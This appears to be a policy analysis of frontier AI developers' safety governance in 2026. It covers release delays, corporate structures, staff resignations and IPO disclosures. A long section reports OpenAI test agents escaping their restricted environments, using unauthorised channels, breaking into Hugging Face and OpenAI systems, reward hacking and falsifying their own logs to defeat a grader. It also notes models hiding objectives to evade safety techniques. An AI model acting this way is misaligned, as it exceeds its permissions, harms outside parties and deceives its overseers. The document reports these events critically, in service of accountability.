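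OpenAI's clause resembles the footnote Anthropic had added six months earlier, and it is stricter than Anthropic's wording of February 2026. OpenAI kept strong safeguards as the rule and allowed an exception after a competitor had released something dangerous. For its most capable models, Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors.

OpenAI's conditions are still weak protection, because OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Being safer than a competitor also requires little if that competitor has hardly any safeguards. If every careful company adopted such a clause, a single careless release could let them all lower their safeguards to just above the careless company's. The requirement to announce the change may be the most useful part, since a government would at least learn that standards were falling.

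### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had slowed down, although its policy had not clearly required it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented voluntary steps alongside ideas for legislation. Press accounts differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) report a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The passages CyberScoop quotes from Amodei's essay suggest that the pause in releases was separate from the pretraining delay.

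| Step | How long it lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | No date given | Better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse |
| Wait before a new frontier model may help with research on the capabilities of later models | 14 days after training | The wait is an experiment |
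| Transfer of staff to safety and security work | "Indefinitely" for dozens of people, with more than 100 others to follow | No condition given |

None of these steps is permanent, though the staff transfers come closest. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the people transferred include several senior leaders from the teams that build the models. Amodei proposes legislation requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help to build the next one. Anthropic's own trial is less than a quarter as long.

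The conditions for resuming are vague. Amodei said the company could delay pretraining further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He said the classifiers fell short of the standard that more capable models require. None of the four news accounts mentions a test score or security level that would show when Anthropic had done enough. Amodei also wrote that the company would stop altogether if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In 2023 Anthropic had tied a pause to listed dangers and controls, which outsiders could at least compare with its conduct, but they cannot check its chief executive's beliefs this way.

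Embedded evaluators may fill part of this gap. CyberScoop reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have people inside Anthropic. They could in principle confirm that a delay is real, which is roughly the use Fudenberg and Koh had in mind, but they have no power to extend the delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is short by other measures. Ortutay reports that METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make more progress in a year than it had in the previous one. In Gan's model, the pace that would be best for the labs collectively adds 51 months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes the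 essay as a step in the right direction but argues that getting risk very low would require many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

The delay is still evidence that a frontier developer can hold back without being forced to by a law or an accident. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. It isn't clear that the decision cost the company much. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9% higher that day. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have reacted to something else, such as the rumours Nolan describes from that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

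### The "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that a careful company does more good at the front of the AI race than outside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) accepted that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He thinks a careful leader can counter this with a "race to the top", because other companies can copy its published safety techniques and have to match its conduct to attract the best staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

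Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued in October 2026 that Anthropic's conduct did not fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists his nine complaints. Four concern speed: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of computing power to accelerate AI research, and the 26% of AI development tasks that Claude now leads. Two concern the company's promises, namely the RSP rewrite and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. The other three concern Anthropic's dealings with government:

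- Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back.
- It commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".
- It shared a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of the clearest. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, after strengthening its safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting. His list also included strict filters on biology, support for SB 53 and for export controls,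 a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and a clash with the US Department of War.

He said Calvin's four points about speed described ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the framework changes as necessary for flexibility. He took responsibility for the three dealings with government and agreed that Anthropic could have handled them better.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial cost for safety. His theory also depends on rivals following its example, and the record on that is mixed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within about eight months of the first RSP, although governments were also pressing for them. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But Amodei told Calvin that rivals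 sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it. The filters mainly protect people other than Anthropic's customers, so the market incentives in Tsoy's model give Anthropic little reward for them.

Calvin's points about speed are also harder to dismiss than Amodei suggests. If the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, the company has to keep buying chips and automating research to stay ahead, and each advance puts pressure on its rivals. Rivals that copied Anthropic's strong promises may also copy the weaker ones.

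Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already leading the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A slowdown that preserved the companies' current ranking would benefit the leader. The proposal may still be right, but this is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the terms.

### How other developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index roughly compares AI companies on safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI at or beyond human level.

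Those grades predate Anthropic's rewrite. They also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. Still, the gap between the leaders and the rest supports one part of Anthropic's argument, because a pause by the higher-scoring companies would leave AI development to the lower-scoring ones. The leaders have also had failures. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that in spring 2025 Google DeepMind took weeks to publish a safety report for its flagship model, and that OpenAI had reportedly cut its safety testing from months to days.

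### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Even if they all want to go more slowly, competition law (antitrust law in the US) is an obstacle to their agreeing to do so. It exists to stop competitors from making deals at their customers' expense. An agreement to produce less is a standard example, because scarcity raises prices. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release nothing new for a year, customers could argue that the companies had formed a cartel, whatever their motives.

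Felstead discusses how developers could cooperate to make AI safer by testing each other's models, telling each other about accidents, pooling computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. A joint pause looks most like an illegal limit on output. Sharing information is legally safer, but details of a rival's unreleased model could help companies coordinate in other ways. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if they would win. The US authorities' joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors applied only until 2024, and that year Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

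Felstead proposes new legislation and clearer guidance from regulators. The legislation would follow existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research, and could create safe harbours, which are conditions under which companies know they are acting legally. US law already has a partial model. Companies that register a joint research venture with the government face ordinary rather than triple damages if they lose an antitrust case over it. Companies can also already seek guidance by describing a plan to the Department of Justice and asking whether it would sue. Two developers could use this procedure to seek clearance for a narrow agreement, such as one to pause training whenever a model escaped from a test.

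Any exemption would have to be narrow, because a few large companies could otherwise agree to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals in the name of safety. An exemption would also not force companies to keep their agreements. A firm with little to lose from a disaster could still break one, and an American exemption would not bind developers in China. Competition law also does not explain why companies have waited so little on their own, because it restricts agreements and leaves each company free to delay its own model. If a government ordered every developer to pause, the companies would not need an agreement, so competition law would not be an obstacle.

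## Whether boards, trusts and staff can put safety before revenue

Unless a government orders a pause, only a developer's own directors, owners and staff can make it hold back a model that would sell. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual structures meant to keep profit from being the deciding factor, but both depend on investors who put in money expecting rapid growth.

### What investors have paid for

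In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By September there was talk of $2 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company published before listing its shares. At that rate, $2 trillion is about 30 years of sales, which makes sense only if buyers expect revenue to multiply. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure to keep offering better models to justify such valuations.

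Anthropic's revenue seems to depend heavily on how its newest models compare with its rivals'. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers slow for Anthropic and blames mainly on a period when customers found its models less impressive than OpenAI's. If growth had stopped for the next three months, the company would have earned about $7.6 billion less than if it had kept growing at that rate.

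Anthropic has also promised to spend money it has not yet earned. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) that the prospectus lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic will owe this money whether or not it has a new model ready to bring in revenue.

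Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months, however. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand in October and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. The pressure to release models quickly comes from the growth it has promised and from rivals who would not wait.

The plan Anthropic has given investors is more worrying. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, fears this route to superintelligence. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But a month later it delayed its next model on its own, so its management evidently kept some freedom to depart from the plan.

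### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose as well as a commercial one. In its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company conceded that this status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap.

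Three classes of share hold most of the voting power under the structure that Anthropic filed in October 2026:

| Class | Holder | What it decides | How its power can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No end date, but open to amendment |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | Has 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the other directors | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
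| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Has the other 49.9% | Gains the founders' votes if their share lapses |

Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and employees hold shares that carry votes on only a few matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Founder control is therefore common, but it is unusual for a trust to pick most of the board.

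Public shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but they can't replace the people who ordered it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case their share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

The founders keep their 50.1% of shareholder votes however few other shares they own. Based on the share counts Lichtenberg reports, the seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, and they have pledged to give away 80% of that. They would then control most shareholder votes with about 2% of the stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also concentrates decisions about safety in a very small group.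 The founders would still have a financial interest in the share price, since the fifth that each founder keeps would be worth more than $5 billion at a $2 trillion valuation.

If Anthropic had a model worth billions in sales that some directors thought unsafe, the chief executive and the designated safety officer would make the first decision. The board can overrule them or dismiss the chief executive, who is himself a director and whose sister, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board. If the board will not act, the trust can replace a majority of the directors. But the trust has no vote on an ordinary release. Anthropic needs the trust to approve a risk report only when the company goes ahead largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway. Trustees who objected a few days before a launch would have to persuade their directors or quickly find new ones.

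The best feature of the arrangement is that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Four of the five seats are filled. The trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz regards the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. They may still be good judges of whether managers are being reckless, but they will need someone else to explain test results to them.

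Mowshowitz also finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders cannot do it alone, so a chief executive would need wide support inside the company to remove an inconvenient trustee. But in a dispute over a very profitable release, employees who own stock would have a financial reason to side with management. The trust has not yet faced such a dispute in public. Its appointees became a majority of the board only in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan had joined.

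### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's board faced a dispute of this kind in November 2023, when the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had accused him of a lack of candour, not of releasing something dangerous. But they could not make the dismissal last, even though they had a clear legal right to dismiss him. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure itself to that episode.

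OpenAI at first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, pressed it to reconsider. Under the plan they accepted in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and, in more detail, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

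- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- A Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
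- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

OpenAI's structure is stronger on paper than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against profit, whereas OpenAI's must consider only the mission, not profit, when they decide a safety question. OpenAI's committee can also stop a launch without first replacing anyone. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original plan, welcomed the mission-only rule as a critical foundation for the other conditions.

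Other critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but the attempt failed, which rather supports Weissman's view.

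The conditions also have gaps. Only two of the foundation's directors must stay off the company's board, so the others can sit on both and supervise their own decisions. The foundation's board can also choose to give up control. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. He can hire experts to review the plan at the foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives him no veto.

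OpenAI has since strengthened the committee. Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment, who now sees a real risk of losing control of AI very soon, joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He has more relevant expertise than any of Anthropic's trustees. Investor pressure may also be about to grow, since OpenAI disclosed in June that it had filed confidentially for its own stock market listing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

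Later that September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company announced the delay a day before AI executives met President Trump, so it had an incentive to look careful, but its employees' objections still delayed a product.

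These structures do best on one of the five questions, who has the power to stop, because each lets people outside management block a release or replace those who insist on it. They do less well on the other four. OpenAI's committee also oversees development, but the strongest measure in the conditions is halting a release, and a model can do damage inside the company before it is released. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and more often if needed, but the memorandum sets no deadline for reporting an accident. Anthropic's trust has no duty to report anything to a government. Neither structure sets a limit on acceptable risk. California could take OpenAI to court for breaking the conditions, but the memorandum sets no penalty.

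### What departing staff can tell outsiders

Staff can see problems that directors miss, and in 2026 several resigned publicly. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior staff departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February, though the reasons varied.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. He objected that their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he did not call the safety work fake. Hubinger, who shared his view of the danger, replied that Anthropic was trying its best.

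David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October and published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture broken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to learn from those industries and thinks the push for safety has to come from outside. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according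 to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier developers. If enough skilled people followed his advice, the companies would find it harder to continue as they are. But the researchers whose concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra could raise them only because they still worked for its developer. If only the most worried people leave, a company loses its internal critics but keeps most of its ability to build models.

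After a wave of departures from OpenAI in 2024, a commentary in Lawfare argued that such resignations are strong evidence that a company is no longer serious about safety. It reasoned that people who believe AI could be deadly would leave a leading developer only if they had reached that conclusion, because they would be giving up perhaps their best chance of making AI safe. The argument has some force, but it assumes that they leave for one reason. People also resign because they are exhausted, have quarrelled with a manager or have earned enough to stop working.

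Robinson can credibly describe what he saw, such as how OpenAI prepared its launches and whom it hired. Outsiders could check some of this by asking OpenAI how many of its safety staff have worked in aviation or nuclear power. Neither he nor Coxon can establish how likely a catastrophe is.

It is also hard to tell how typical they are. Contented employees seldom write essays, which makes a company look worse than it is, but frightened employees keep quiet too, which has the opposite effect. Shortly before Robinson resigned, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny, which relays TechCrunch's report on the resignation, notes that TechCrunch did not mention any link between the two events. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues may have concluded that it was risky to talk. That kind of fear is one reason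 some new state laws protect whistleblowers. Some employees who stay also seem to have doubts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that current employees of AI companies invite him to give talks and keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

### Whether a stock-market listing helps

A listing may also make a company more careful, because the company has to tell investors what could go wrong. US law lets investors sue over a prospectus that is false or misleading on an important point. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing of roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that it could lose track of its own operations as its models write more of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. It also says the models have become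 better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

These are serious admissions, and a regulator could base questions on them. But Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly. Warnings also protect the company, since investors will find it harder to sue over a danger that Anthropic told them about. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a model that escaped from a test and did no expensive damage might never appear in a quarterly report.

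Shareholders do stand to lose money from an accident. Mills notes that Trump and others expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful. A listed company's share price also reflects the damage within minutes. This should encourage managers to prevent accidents that a company can survive.

The incentive is much weaker for the largest disasters. Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and its shareholders would bear only a small part of the cost. Some shareholders have a broader interest in caution. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company would lose far more from a catastrophe in the rest of its portfolio than it could gain from one developer getting ahead. But under Anthropic's share structure, the fund's votes would almost never change the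 outcome.

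## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and what followed

Between May and September 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their restricted environments and broke into outside computer systems. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps by itself. The best-known target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was experimental and OpenAI never intended to release it, so the incidents illustrate how a developer handles danger in work that no customer sees, and what public authorities can do afterwards.

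### What OpenAI knew and what it decided

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with a longer technical report on 26 August. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) adds the alert of 27 June, and Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes the two pauses and the September escape.

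| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message channel, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Work on the models went on |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to agents moving through the company's network | They let the evaluation continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | Security staff repaired it, and testing resumed |
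| 19–21 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the Hugging Face intrusion of the week before | They began stopping the tests, and OpenAI went public |
| Late July | The investigation was under way | OpenAI paused training for two weeks |
| 20 September | An agent under test reached the internet again | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models a second time |

Several people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem before Hugging Face was harmed. One team had seen the message channel in May, and on-call staff had traced the June alert to it. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the channel or how much the agents were using it. OpenAI now concedes that it was slow to escalate these warnings. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a post the same day that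 they should have done so.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not know about it for a week. Hugging Face noticed first, and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI, writing as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. California's attorney general says OpenAI realised it had lost control only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says it found out from its own alert on 19 July.

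Sabin reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says no customer data was affected. The episode is still close to the loss of control that some people worry about.

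OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers events from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first signs in May and the week in which the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

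METR and Redwood told Forlini that the review found the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the software that marked a test of hacking skills. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding the answers, but METR and Redwood said the agents already knew how to produce the answers. The agents spent part of their effort falsifying the logs of their own actions, which was pointless because OpenAI's version of the marking software did not make the check they were trying to defeat. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in, but hundreds took part.

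### Two pauses and a breach in Australia

During the first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. The company also moved staff to security and alignment work. Some research was resuming by late August, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI says these steps came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

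OpenAI also wrote new rules for itself. They require monitoring of a model's written reasoning during training and testing whenever the model uses software tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading public model that summer. They also set out more clearly who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the default had been to let it continue.

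The escape of 20 September did far less damage than the one in July. An agent working on an information search sent questions to a public chatbot, although it had no permission to use the internet. OpenAI published a report five days later. The escape was the first of its kind that the company had acknowledged since announcing stronger controls on 18 August, and Kahn concluded that those controls were insufficient. Micah Carroll, a member of OpenAI's staff, wrote that the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether. OpenAI said training would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences again by attacking them.

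Kahn adds that the report may not have covered everything that happened that weekend. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

By then OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have found the June breach only when it searched old records, as it had failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was going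 on. The delay therefore does not prove that OpenAI hid anything. Either way, the Australian government could not protect the portal while it was unaware of the breach.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. The larger figure includes much milder conduct, and most of the cases examined by late September had caused no known harm outside the companies.

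### What part commercial pressure played

OpenAI's own explanation concerns how it trained the models and where it applied its safeguards. It names no commercial motive.

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward, whether or not the developer intended it. OpenAI found that one agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software, gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. During a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, attempts to get round the rules became more common, and OpenAI says the rewards reinforced them. The racing-game agent failed in the same way. The agents also rarely gave up. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

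The missing safeguards are harder to explain. OpenAI tested the models without many of the protections it gives its customers, to find out what the models could do. It later repeated the test with the ordinary ChatGPT setup and found that this could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it used on many training runs and most of its internal coding work but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

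Developers have a good reason to take some protections off during a test, since a model that refuses dangerous requests will look less capable than it is. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which needn't interfere with the model. Monitoring does use computing power, and OpenAI says it is now devoting significantly more of it to this purpose. OpenAI had therefore used a cheaper option when a safer one existed. It has published nothing that shows whether anyone weighed the two, or whether staff never extended the monitoring to this kind of test.

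The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its defences were too weak. David Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture in similar terms when he resigned from the company. But the state has yet to prove its case in court, and Robinson's view of the culture does not establish why staff let a particular test continue on 27 June.

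The inference is still plausible. OpenAI protected people who used its products better than it protected strangers whom its experiments might harm, as the economics of externalities would predict. Hugging Face was not paying OpenAI to make its tests safe. But the incident was also expensive for OpenAI. A company that cared only about profit would have switched the monitoring on if it had foreseen two pauses and a string of lawsuits. Poor judgement about the risk may explain the failure to do so as much as the pursuit of revenue does, although hurry makes poor judgement more likely.

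In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. This makes it less likely that the cause was peculiar to OpenAI. We can't tell from this whether a commercial incentive contributed or the cause was only a difficult technical problem, because the companies share both.

### How the authorities responded

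American authorities relied mainly on consumer protection laws that long predate AI agents. State attorneys general acted first. Alabama's subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and others asked the company to preserve internal documents. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter in which a group of states said OpenAI might have violated state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws.

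The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer. The investigation became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name.

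The FTC can act against conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers, a power that fits some of the incidents better than others. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images, which is a familiar kind of consumer harm. The best-known attack, however, was on another company, Hugging Face, so the FTC would probably have to argue that OpenAI had misled the public about its precautions or put Hugging Face's users at risk. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

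Florida has asked for the most drastic remedy. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face attack, over harm to ChatGPT's users. He accused the company of exploiting their data and safety to raise its market value, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, and cited the Hugging Face and Australian breaches among his reasons. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that he wants to stop OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Uthmeier said he was asking the court "to do what OpenAI will not do for itself". OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

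An injunction on those terms would be the first outside control over OpenAI's research to result from these incidents. It would be an odd way to impose one, because a single state judge would have to decide which guardrails are good enough for the world's most advanced models, in a lawsuit that began over harm to ChatGPT's users.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the testing itself. The state argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards and that its experiments are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community at large. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks compensation for people who lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley,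 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

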